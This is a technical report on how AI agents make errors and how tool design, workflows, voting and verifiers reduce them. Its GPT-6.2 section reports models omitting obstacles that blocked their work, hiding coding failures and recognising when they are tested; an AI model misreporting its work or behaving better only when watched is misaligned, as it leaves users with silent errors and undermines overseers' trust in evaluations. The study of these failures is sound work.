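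Even so, the gains have been large. On the sound airline tasks in the Princeton tests, the failure rate roughly halved between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own tasks for Codex, its coding agent. These flags don't cover ordinary mistakes, though an agent that exceeds its authority may have misread its instructions.

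OpenAI credits the improvement to changes throughout training, from the choice of text for the first stage to the grading in reinforcement learning. Comparing two finished models can't show which change mattered most, and sometimes the harness has changed as well. Albayaydh and colleagues report that the best success rate on WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly 18 months. The later figure, however, came from an agent with a specialised harness.

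Training can also make an error more common. For example, after Yin and colleagues trained a small model to reason before calling tools, the model hallucinated tool use far more often.

### When longer reasoning helps

Reinforcement learning also trains models to write out longer reasoning before they act. This works very well when the model's context contains all the necessary information, as in the running-sum task.

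The gains are smaller on plans with many conditions. In TravelPlanner, a 2024 test, a model must plan a trip of several days that meets a long list of requirements. Albayaydh and colleagues report that GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models about 10%. Adding outside software that formally checked the plans raised the rate to about 65%.

More reasoning can also make an agent worse. Albayaydh and colleagues cite Princeton's agent leaderboard, where higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. Another study they review tested ten leading agents and found that extra reasoning at each step did not reliably help. The study's explanation is a "context ceiling", beyond which the model can't make good use of more text.

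Reasoning works from what the agent has already read. It can correct an arithmetic error, but it can't supply a record the agent never retrieved, and it seldom corrects a misread screenshot. The highest level of reasoning effort may not be the most accurate, so developers need to test several levels on their own tasks.

### GPT-6.2: fewer improper actions, more omissions

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, these November 2026 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

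An omission like this can do more harm than the obstacle itself. Suppose an agent has to total a year's refunds from 12 monthly files, and one is missing. Someone can look for the file if the agent reports the gap, but if it presents the sum of the other 11 as the year's total, the error may enter the accounts unnoticed.

Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by the news site The New Stack that OpenAI's tests found Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline omits what Astra was compared with. Without a starting rate, readers also can't tell how often a user would encounter the problem.

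The cause of the omissions is uncertain. A model could leave out an obstacle because it lost track of it in a long context, or because its training rewarded reports that sounded complete, although OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which suggests intent.

The fall in improper actions is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will understate how often it acts improperly in real work. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and therefore interprets similar scores from a newer model as a sign that its behaviour has worsened.

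OpenAI also found that adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. A company that builds its own agent on these models would have to write similar instructions itself. Instructions vary widely in how much they help, as the earlier tests with missing arguments and missing tools showed.

When an obstacle produces an error message, the harness can attach a list of every failed tool call to the agent's final report, whatever the model writes. This is better than relying on an instruction, because even if the model describes its work misleadingly, the user would see, for example, that a file had failed to open.

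### Making a malformed call impossible

Constrained output is the clearest case of an error that design can bring to zero. It works by restricting which tokens the software can pick. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer lists the tools, the names of their arguments and the type of value each argument takes. Software turns this list into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid call.
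2. While the model writes a call, the software keeps track of how far through the grammar it has got.
3. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid call, and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token as usual.
5. The token that ends the call becomes available only when the call is complete.

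If A is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, the new probability of a permitted token is p(t) divided by the sum of p over A. Every other token has a probability of exactly zero, so the software never picks it. This works however good the model is, but only if the grammar matches what the tool accepts and the harness discards any call cut off by a length limit.

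The grammar prevents four of ToolScan's seven kinds of tool-call error: invalid formats, invented tool names, invented argument names and wrong types. It doesn't prevent missing or repeated calls, and a wrong value can still fit the grammar. The Thinkingbox tests showed that wrong values are the bigger problem in recent models.

A grammar can even make a wrong value more likely. Suppose the model is about to write the reservation ID in a cancellation call for the customer with two reservations. It assigns 55% to the ID of next week's trip, 25% to that of next month's, and 20% to the word "unknown". If the grammar allows only the two IDs, their probabilities rise to about 69% and 31%. Without the grammar, "unknown" would have produced an error message, and the agent might then have asked the customer which trip she meant. With the grammar, the agent is more likely to cancel the wrong trip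 without any warning. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the model a valid way to express doubt, such as a tool that asks the customer a question.

Some indirect evidence suggests that well-formatted calls are not always more accurate. Many models have a function-calling mode, in which they write calls in a dedicated format instead of ordinary text. Albayaydh and colleagues report that, on leaderboard tasks offering several functions, models in this mode made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 times for models that followed a written prompt. Not all function-calling modes use a grammar, so this isn't a direct test of constrained output.

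A stricter grammar can also exclude some wrong values. The airline's software could work out which reservations are eligible for cancellation and put only their IDs in the grammar, so the model could not write the ID of an ineligible one. But this works only for rules the software can check.

### Giving the model less to work out

Agents sometimes make a valid but wrong tool call because they made a mistake in a simple step. *Aegis* (Song, Su et al., 2025) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on tasks involving airline bookings, retail orders, computer files, customer service records and medical records. The researchers read the logs of 142 failed attempts and looked for the first part of each task that went wrong. Often the agent had all the information it needed but miscalculated an average, compared two prices incorrectly or misapplied the airline's rules on changing a booking.

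When the researchers then showed the model only the information needed for the failed operation, such as the list of times it had to average, it consistently got the operation right. It could also apply the airline's rules correctly when it saw them alone. Song and colleagues conclude that the rest of the context, including instructions, earlier messages and irrelevant tool results, had distracted the model. The short prompt also made the job easier because the researchers had already picked out the relevant facts and named the operation, which the agent has to do itself during a task.

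Song and colleagues left the models, their prompts and the tasks unchanged, and altered what the tools did:

- A tool that returns some of a patient's records also reports how many there are in total.
- The command for changing folders confirms the new folder and lists its contents.
- A product search also returns the products sorted by price.
- A reservation record states whether the rules allow changes, and the tool for changing reservations rejects any change that they forbid.
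- A request for a customer's profile also returns the customer's orders.

Averaged over the three models, these changes raised the success rate by 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the kind of task. The gain was 11.8 points on tasks the researchers studied when designing the changes and 7.0 points on tasks they had set aside. The 7.0-point gain is a better guide to what other developers could expect. A small model already trained specifically for tool use gained 8.8 points on the set-aside tasks, so better tools can add to the benefits of training.

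Song and colleagues also counted how GPT-4.1 failed on the 150 tasks they had studied. Added up over the five kinds of task, the counts are:

| First thing that went wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't find the information it needed | 13 | 2 |
| Lost track of its current folder | 3 | 1 |
| Mishandled a tool's results | 14 | 6 |
| Broke or misapplied a rule | 4 | 4 |
| Didn't follow the user's instructions | 7 | 11 |
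| Ran out of turns or tokens | 12 | 8 |
| All failures | 53 | 32 |

Failures to follow the user's instructions became more common because some agents now got far enough to fail in this way. Similarly, with the medical records, all ten failures to find information disappeared, but the agents now read much more, and four tasks ran out of tokens. Because fixing one error can lead to others, removing an error that causes a quarter of all failures will usually reduce failures by less than a quarter.

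Rule failures stayed at four, even though the airline's tool now checked the rules. A tool can reject a forbidden change, but it can't help when an agent wrongly tells a customer that a permitted change is forbidden, because the agent then never calls the tool. The note in the reservation record should prevent that mistake, but four failures before and after are too few to show whether it does.

Song and colleagues compare their gains with o3's improvement of two to three points over its predecessor, o1, on airline and retail tasks, and advise developers to improve the tools before training a model. That comparison is now dated, because GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.2 by far more on the Princeton team's airline tasks, and newer models may make fewer mistakes on simple comparisons. But changing a tool is still cheap, and it reduced the average cost of running the three models by 7% to 18% because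 the agents needed fewer turns. On the medical tasks, however, the cost rose by about 30%.

### Fewer tools and more questions

Giving the agent fewer tools is often the simplest design change. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, a few irrelevant tools made GPT-5's plans much worse. Albayaydh and colleagues also report that, in tests with thousands of real tools, failures increased as the collection became larger and more varied.

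Removing a tool also rules out every error that requires it. An agent that can look up reservations but not cancel them will never cancel the wrong trip, though a member of staff then has to handle cancellations. An airline could give its refund agent only the tools for refunds, but a customer who also wants to change her seat would then need another agent or a person.

Clarifying questions prevent errors caused by unclear requests. An agent should ask one when qL is greater than c, where q is the probability that its best guess is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of asking. If cancelling the wrong trip costs $400 and a question takes $2 worth of the customer's time, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 0.5%. For a flight search that it can easily repeat, it should usually guess.

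OpenAI describes a similar policy for GPT-6 Astra, which fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, so asking causes less delay. If the user doesn't reply, it goes ahead on sensible assumptions where appropriate, so it still sometimes guesses.

The rule works only if the agent can estimate q, and agents' stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right. For high-stakes actions, the developer can decide when the agent must ask, instead of leaving that to the model. For example, the harness could require a question whenever a customer with more than one reservation asks to cancel "my flight". Some customers would find the question unnecessary, and the agent may still use the answer incorrectly, as happened in the NoisyToolBench tests.

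### Fixed workflows and their price

In a fixed workflow, ordinary code decides the order of the steps, and the model handles only the parts that need language or judgement. For a refund, the code could identify the customer, fetch her reservations, and check the booking time, the cabin class and whether the airline cancelled the flight. The model would work out which trip she means and whether her insurance covers her reason for cancelling. The code would then ask her to confirm before cancelling the trip.

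Suppose an agent makes eight decisions on such a request without the workflow and two with it. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, the workflow lowers the failure rate from 7.7% to 2.0% with no improvement in the model. If the workflow's code is correct, the agent also cannot skip the eligibility check or cancel before the customer has confirmed.

*Aegis* gives a small example of better design reducing errors. In the retail tasks, agents always looked up a customer's profile before the orders, and the two lookups together took four to seven turns. GPT-4.1 had failed five tasks by running out of turns, and it completed three of them once a single call returned both the profile and the orders.

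Developers can set more of a job's steps in advance when the job is more regular. Song and colleagues found that four of their five kinds of work had steps that appeared in more than 70% of the tasks. The exception was work with computer files, where one user may want to rename a folder and another to search a log, so a fixed sequence would suit few requests. Even in regular work, a combined lookup wastes tokens when the agent doesn't need the extra result.

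A refund workflow will also receive requests that its designers didn't foresee. A customer might want to cancel her own ticket but move her daughter to an earlier flight. A free-running agent might handle this, while the workflow would have to pass it to staff or force it into the wrong category. If a rule in the code is wrong, the workflow will make the same mistake on every request the rule covers.

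## Can repetition and voting bring errors to zero?

A developer can lower an agent's error rate without a better model or better tools by asking the model the same question several times and taking the answer that gets the most votes. In one experiment, a small model completed more than a million steps without an error this way. Voting reduces errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it can't remove errors that most of the attempts share, no matter how many times the developer asks.

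### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Each move starts from the position the previous move left. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, reported in its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), that reasoning models that had to write out a whole solution failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

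Each call to a model in the researchers' system, MAKER, covers a single move. The call gives the model the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure to follow. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, which go into the next call. In the running-sum experiment, old mistakes made new ones more likely. That can't happen here, because no call contains a long record of earlier moves.

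For each move, the harness collected replies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. The researchers set k to 3, so each move needed at least three replies. They also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, and requested another. In one discarded reply, the model misread which disks it could move, reasoned in circles for 2,048 tokens and never finished its answer.

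The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model that got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. The researchers chose it after measuring several models' error rates on samples of moves and estimating what the full task would cost with each. It was the cheapest of the proprietary models they compared, by thousands of dollars. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have cost less, but OpenAI's service was more dependable. The full run took more than three million calls, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

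This error-free run is limited evidence on its own, because a system that got one move in a million wrong would still finish the puzzle without an error about 35% of the time. The voting record is stronger evidence. After the third round of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. A weaker rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes would also have produced a perfect solution.

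### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that votes are independent, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones. If we turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one, we get a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as this mirror image. Every winning sequence has a mirror image, and the ratio is always the same, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins. As a probability:

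P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99, the odds for a single vote are 99 to 1, and each extra vote in the required lead multiplies them by 99. For the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Required lead (k) | Chance that a move is wrong | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0% |
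| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

A longer task needs a proportionally lower error rate per step. Increasing the lead by one vote divides the error rate by about 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead, k, therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. To complete s steps with probability t, k must be at least ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up to a whole number. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls, so a lead of four requires just over four calls per step.

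Voting takes many calls when the model is only slightly better than a coin toss. With p = 0.6, each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is right by 1.5. A 99% chance of a perfect solution would require a lead of 46 votes, or about 230 calls for every move. If p is below one half and there is a single rival answer, more voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

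The steps also have to be small. If each call had to write 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, and the harness would need a huge number of calls before two correct replies agreed. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, so MAKER votes on every move instead of comparing finished solutions.

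*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares this design to error-correcting codes, which let phones and hard disks deliver exact data despite imperfect hardware. Errors stay close to zero because the system corrects them at each stage, before they build up. The comparison is loose because codes check data by fixed rules, while MAKER relies on random repetition.

### What MAKER took for granted

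The researchers supplied the plan, and voting checked only whether each reply followed it. The plan they used works for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, it builds the tower on the middle peg, so MAKER could carry out all 2,097,151 moves exactly as instructed, pick the right answer in every vote and still end with the wrong result. Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish execution from what they call insight, and Cognizant names planning as the next problem.

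Each move also had only one right answer, and software could check whether replies matched exactly. Two good messages to an airline customer may not share a single sentence, so counting identical replies would be useless for them. Tool calls are easier to compare, because they consist of a name and a few arguments. But the harness has to hold the vote before it runs the tool, because it can't, for example, cancel five reservations and keep the best result.

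Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one. The right answer doesn't need more than half of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, voting will still pick the right answer given enough votes.

One objection is that a short program solves the Towers of Hanoi perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues agree, but reply that they used the puzzle to find out whether language models can carry out long procedures. To the objection that most real tasks tolerate a few errors, they reply that a task that tolerates none reveals rare kinds of failure. Both replies are reasonable, but the first objection still limits the method's practical value, because ordinary code can usually carry out a step with a rule as explicit as MAKER's, and with less computation. Voting is most useful for steps that need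 a language model but still have a definite answer, such as working out which of two trips a customer means.

The same researchers made a first attempt at a less scripted task, multiplying two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. Some model calls proposed ways to split the problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. So voting can also help choose a plan, at least in arithmetic, where there are well-known ways to split a problem and the final answer is exact.

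### The move that took 18 votes

Even in this regular puzzle, the errors were not fully independent. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, so the last number is the top disk. In the published examples of wrong replies to this move, the model read one peg's list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2, and put disk 13 on the pile.

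The wrong votes were also divided. Some replies put disk 13 at the start of the peg's list and others put it at the end, and these counted as different answers. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing as the researchers drew extra votes. If the misreading had been more common and the resulting lists had been identical, more voting would have confirmed the error.

Meyerson and colleagues looked for more shared errors by counting the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and all moves equally hard, there should have been one or two at most. The count was much higher when they accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such replies lowered it, and they think this may have been critical to the result. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. A model whose reasoning has gone wrong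 tends to write too much and get the format wrong, so a harness that repairs the format removes a sign that the answer may be wrong.

A small trial would probably not have exposed the problem. Before the main run, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But if the model reliably failed on one move in 100,000, the full puzzle would contain about ten such moves, while a sample of 10,000 would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including one.

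### Why shared errors set a floor

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to office work. Its system, from the software vendor Lyzr, splits a job such as checking an invoice into small actions. For each action, it collects five answers from small models, using models from different companies or separate runs of a model. Software groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "$5M" and "$5,000,000", and the largest group wins. If the vote is too close, the system collects more answers, up to 13 in total.

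If five independent voters are each wrong 5% of the time, at least three of them will be wrong on about 0.12% of actions. For 13 voters, Patel and colleagues give an error rate of 3.4 per million, the standard known in manufacturing as Six Sigma. They calculated this figure with the formula for independent errors and did not get it by counting mistakes. (For 13 voters the formula actually gives about one per million.)

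They also analyse what happens when errors are correlated. Let r be the correlation between two voters' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the voters always fail together. Their limit on the error rate of the vote is:

(1 − r) × (error rate with independent voters) + r × p

where p is now the error rate of a single voter. Think of it as a mixture. With probability r, all the voters act as one, and the vote is no better than a single reply. Otherwise they are independent. More voters can shrink only the first term. With p = 1% and r = 0.1, the total never falls below 0.1%, so a million-step task would contain about 1,000 wrong steps. By the same formula, even r = 0.01 would have left MAKER with about ten wrong moves, so the correlation in its votes must have been smaller still.

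This is hard to reconcile with another claim in the paper, that the system can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99 and still meet the Six Sigma standard. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 for different model families. At that correlation and a 5% error rate, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times what the standard allows. To meet the standard with 13 voters, r would have to be about 0.00005 or lower.

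Patel and colleagues' data also suggest that errors were not independent. About 11% of the actions produced a contested vote. If "contested" means a split of three to two or closer, independent errors at a rate of 5% would produce contested votes on only about 2% of actions. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting failed when a task was ambiguous or needed knowledge that none of the models had.

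The formula is exact for the pattern of errors it assumes, but it isn't a limit for every pattern. With very many voters, the share of wrong votes on a request approaches the probability that a single voter gets it wrong. The majority therefore fails on exactly the requests where this probability is above one half. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error that remains with unlimited models in this way.

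Suppose that 2% of an airline's requests are tricky and that the model makes errors only on those. If it gets 40% of the tricky ones wrong, its overall error rate is 0.8%, and a large vote brings that to zero, despite the strong correlation between voters. If it gets 60% of them wrong, its error rate is 1.2%, and a large vote raises it to 2%, because the majority is wrong on every tricky request. The correlation in this case is about 0.6, and the Six Sigma formula would give an error rate of 0.7% after voting. A developer who knows only the average error rate and the correlation can't tell whether voting will help.

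Estimates of how much voting helps real models depend on assumptions about how difficulty varies between requests. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) assumes a hidden factor that affects all voters at once, and measures its strength in pairs of open models from different families. By its estimate, a majority vote among an unlimited number of agents, each wrong 20% of the time, would still be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time.

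### How much do different models' errors overlap?

Developers often hope to avoid shared errors by mixing models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. The errors of more accurate models also coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

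Those models are now old, but newer studies also find large overlaps. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The study attributes the vote's lower score to shared errors. Unequal ability must also have contributed, since the vote counted the weakest model's answer as much as the strongest's.

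On 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. No method that picks one of the models' answers could score higher, because all 15 were wrong on the other 1.6%. To reach 98.4%, a method would have to recognise the right answer even when most of the models gave a different one, which a vote can't do.

Models also make similar errors when they estimate numbers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The correlation between errors was about 0.9 for two answers from the same model and about 0.6 for answers from different models. Models from the same family did not make measurably more similar errors than other models did. Mistakes in the answer key would make models appear to share errors, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect reference answers changed the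 models' average error on each question by only about 5%.

One measure of such overlap is the number of independent voters a group is equivalent to. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock-trading advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, uses the formula 3/(1 + 2ρ) for three voters, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.6, three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent voters. For n voters the formula becomes n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. A group of any size is therefore equivalent to at most ten independent voters if the correlation is 0.1, and at most 2.5 if it is 0.4. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a study in which nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent voters.

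### What mixing model families gains

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much mixing model families reduces the correlation between errors. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Errors in the models' written answers had a similar overall correlation.

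The table applies the Six Sigma formula to these correlations and to those that Patel and colleagues report, assuming an unlimited number of voters that are each wrong 5% of the time. The results are illustrations, since real errors may not follow the pattern the formula assumes.

| Voters | Correlation of errors | Error rate that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Patel and colleagues) | 0.42 | 2.1% |
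| Same model, more random sampling (Patel and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.9% |
| Different families (Patel and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| Same family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 1.8% |
| Different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 1.3% |

Mixing families reduces the correlation in both studies, but Patel and colleagues' figures imply a fivefold reduction in the remaining errors, while Gorbett and colleagues' imply a reduction of less than a third. The studies used different tasks and models, and Patel and colleagues say little about how they measured the correlation.

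A lower correlation also does not necessarily mean far fewer shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues counted how often two models both accepted the same false claim. With the first type of classifier, the rate was 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families. With a second type, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families (8.9%, compared with 8.4%), even though their correlation was lower.

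The explanation is that two models' joint errors depend on their error rates as well as on the correlation. If the models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they are both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models from one family are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong at once 4.2% of the time. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate model from another family lowers this joint error rate to 3.3% if the correlation falls to 0.26. But if the replacement is wrong 15% of the time, the joint error rate is 4.3% even with the lower correlation, so the switch brings no benefit. Joint error rates ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so it makes sense to choose accurate voters first and different families second.

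### Which of an agent's errors can voting repair?

The Thinkingbox tests give a rough idea of how much voting could help current agents. Most of Claude Opus 5's failures were on tasks that it never completed, so voting would not fix them. GPT-5.4 failed mostly on tasks that it sometimes completed, so voting could help it more, but only on tasks where the correct result comes up more often than any single wrong one.

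In the airline refund example, voting would catch an occasional slip, such as copying the ID of next month's trip into the cancellation call. If the customer wrote only "cancel my flight" and every voter assumed she meant the earlier one, voting would help much less, and the five-to-none result would make that assumption look certain.

Developers can make some shared errors vary between voters by giving each voter a different version of the same request. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or adding noise to it, in case a particular wording confuses the model. For an agent with many tools, the harness could also shuffle the list for each voter, so that a preference for the first tool listed, like GPT-4.1's, would largely cancel out across the votes. Neither measure supplies information that all the voters lack. If the booking record shows the wrong insurance status, an agent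 has to check it against another source, and if the customer hasn't said which flight she means, someone has to ask her.

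## Can checking catch the errors that remain?

Checking can remove errors that voting leaves behind, provided the check uses evidence that the agent's attempts lacked. How far checking can reduce errors depends mostly on how often the check accepts a wrong result. A proof checker almost never does, so mathematicians can rely on a proof it accepts, even from a model that often makes mistakes. A second language model accepts wrong results more often, and each repeated check by the same model helps less than the last.

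### What different verifiers can guarantee

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects an agent's output. It can make a false acceptance, which lets an error through, or a false rejection, which usually requires only another attempt.

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, ranks verifiers by the source of their standard of correctness. At the bottom, a model simply declares its own work correct. Next come fixed rules taken from the task, then independent evidence such as a measurement or the result of running a program, and finally formal systems that can prove a property. Yin gives a second language model no credit for being separate from the first, because two models tend to make the same kinds of mistakes. For agents, this way of ranking gives roughly the following order, from weakest to strongest:

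| Verifier | What an acceptance shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model rereading its own work | The model still finds the result plausible | Errors it is inclined to make |
| Another model as judge | A second model finds the result plausible | Errors both models are inclined to make |
| Tests | The work passes the cases tested | Errors in any other case |
| A check of the final database state | The records are as expected | Mistakes in what the check expects, and false statements to the customer |
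| A proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A statement that differs from the one intended |

Human reviewers have no fixed place in this order. They can miss an error that a simple test would catch, especially when reviewing many results in a row, but only a person can say what the task was meant to achieve.

Checking the final database state works especially well in a benchmark such as Thinkingbox, because the researchers worked out the correct state beforehand. An airline can't do that for each new request, but it can still check that the cancellation went through, that only one reservation changed and that the refund equals the fare. These checks would catch an agent that promises a refund without cancelling anything, but they would miss an agent that cancels the wrong trip when two are eligible.

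A verifier may also confirm that a result is right without detecting that something is missing. Putting x = 2 into the equation x² = 4 shows that 2 is a solution, but doesn't show that the model left out −2. Similarly, if a customer asks the agent to cancel every trip her insurance covers and it cancels only one of the two covered trips, a check that the cancelled trip was covered will pass.

### Does it help to ask a model to check its own work?

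The simplest check is to ask the model to review its own work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites two 2024 papers, by Huang et al. and Kamoi et al., which found that this rarely repairs reasoning errors without outside feedback and sometimes lowers accuracy. It also cites a 2025 study by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. The models evidently had the knowledge to spot many of the mistakes but didn't apply it to their own text. A harness may therefore get a better check by presenting the work to the model as someone else's.

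More recent work has focused on supplying the missing feedback. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) used ordinary algebra software to check a model's working while the model was still writing. The software tests each completed equation by substituting numbers for the variables, which takes about 25 milliseconds. If the two sides differ, the software deletes everything after the faulty equation and adds the two values, with a note that the step needs redoing. The model then has to find the correction itself.

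The researchers tested three open models on 2,700 problems, with five attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma 4 12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The gains came from answers where the software had found a fault. Qwen3-30B improved most on problems it solved on only some attempts, and the number of problems it solved all five times rose from 796 to 958.

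Even for Qwen3-30B, about 85% of the wrong answers remained. The software checks each equation separately, so it can't detect when the model misread the question or chose an unsuitable method. It also can't check reasoning written in words.

### The law for imperfect checks

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculated how much an imperfect check helps. Suppose an airline's agent proposes 10,000 cancellations and 5% of them are wrong. A verifier accepts 10% of the wrong proposals and rejects 5% of the right ones. It therefore accepts 9,025 of the 9,500 right proposals and 50 of the 500 wrong ones, so 0.55% of the accepted proposals are wrong.

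The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, here the number of wrong results for each right one. If ε is the error rate before checking, a is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong result and r is the probability that it rejects a right one, then after t independent checks:

odds of an accepted error = ε/(1 − ε) × (a/(1 − r))^t

Each check multiplies the odds by the rate of false acceptance divided by the rate of true acceptance. In the airline example this is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, so every check removes almost nine-tenths of the remaining errors. The table assumes that the agent tries again after each rejection, and its last column applies the same checks to every step of a 100-step task:

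| Checks | Errors among accepted results | Attempts per accepted result | Chance of 100 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.00 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.55% | 1.10 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 1.17 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 1.23 | 99.4% |

A check lowers the error rate only if it is more likely to accept a right result than a wrong one. If it never accepts a wrong result, a single check leaves no errors, however unreliable the agent is, though a less reliable agent needs more attempts.

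False rejections matter more if people have to deal with them. In the airline example, the first check rejects 475 right proposals and 450 wrong ones, so staff who reviewed the rejections would find nothing wrong with more than half of them.

Feedback can also save a great deal of computation. Zhao and colleagues constructed tasks in which a wrong step leaves no later sign and the agent can only repeat each question and compare the answers, as in voting. They proved that to complete n steps with a failure probability of at most δ, such an agent needs on average at least

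n/(4γ²) × ln(n/(8δ))

model calls, where γ is the difference in probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. If the model is right 60% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, γ is 0.2. A 1,000-step task with a 1% risk of failure then takes at least 59 calls per step, and a million-step task at least 102. With a perfect check after every answer, the agent would need an average of 1.7 calls and 1.7 checks per step, regardless of the length of the task. Real tasks often do give some sign that an earlier step was wrong, so the advantage would usually be smaller.

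### How often to check

If checking every step uses too many resources, the harness can save a checkpoint, let the agent take several steps, and then check them together. If the check fails, the agent returns to the checkpoint and repeats the whole group. Larger groups need fewer checks, but the agent has to repeat more work when a check fails.

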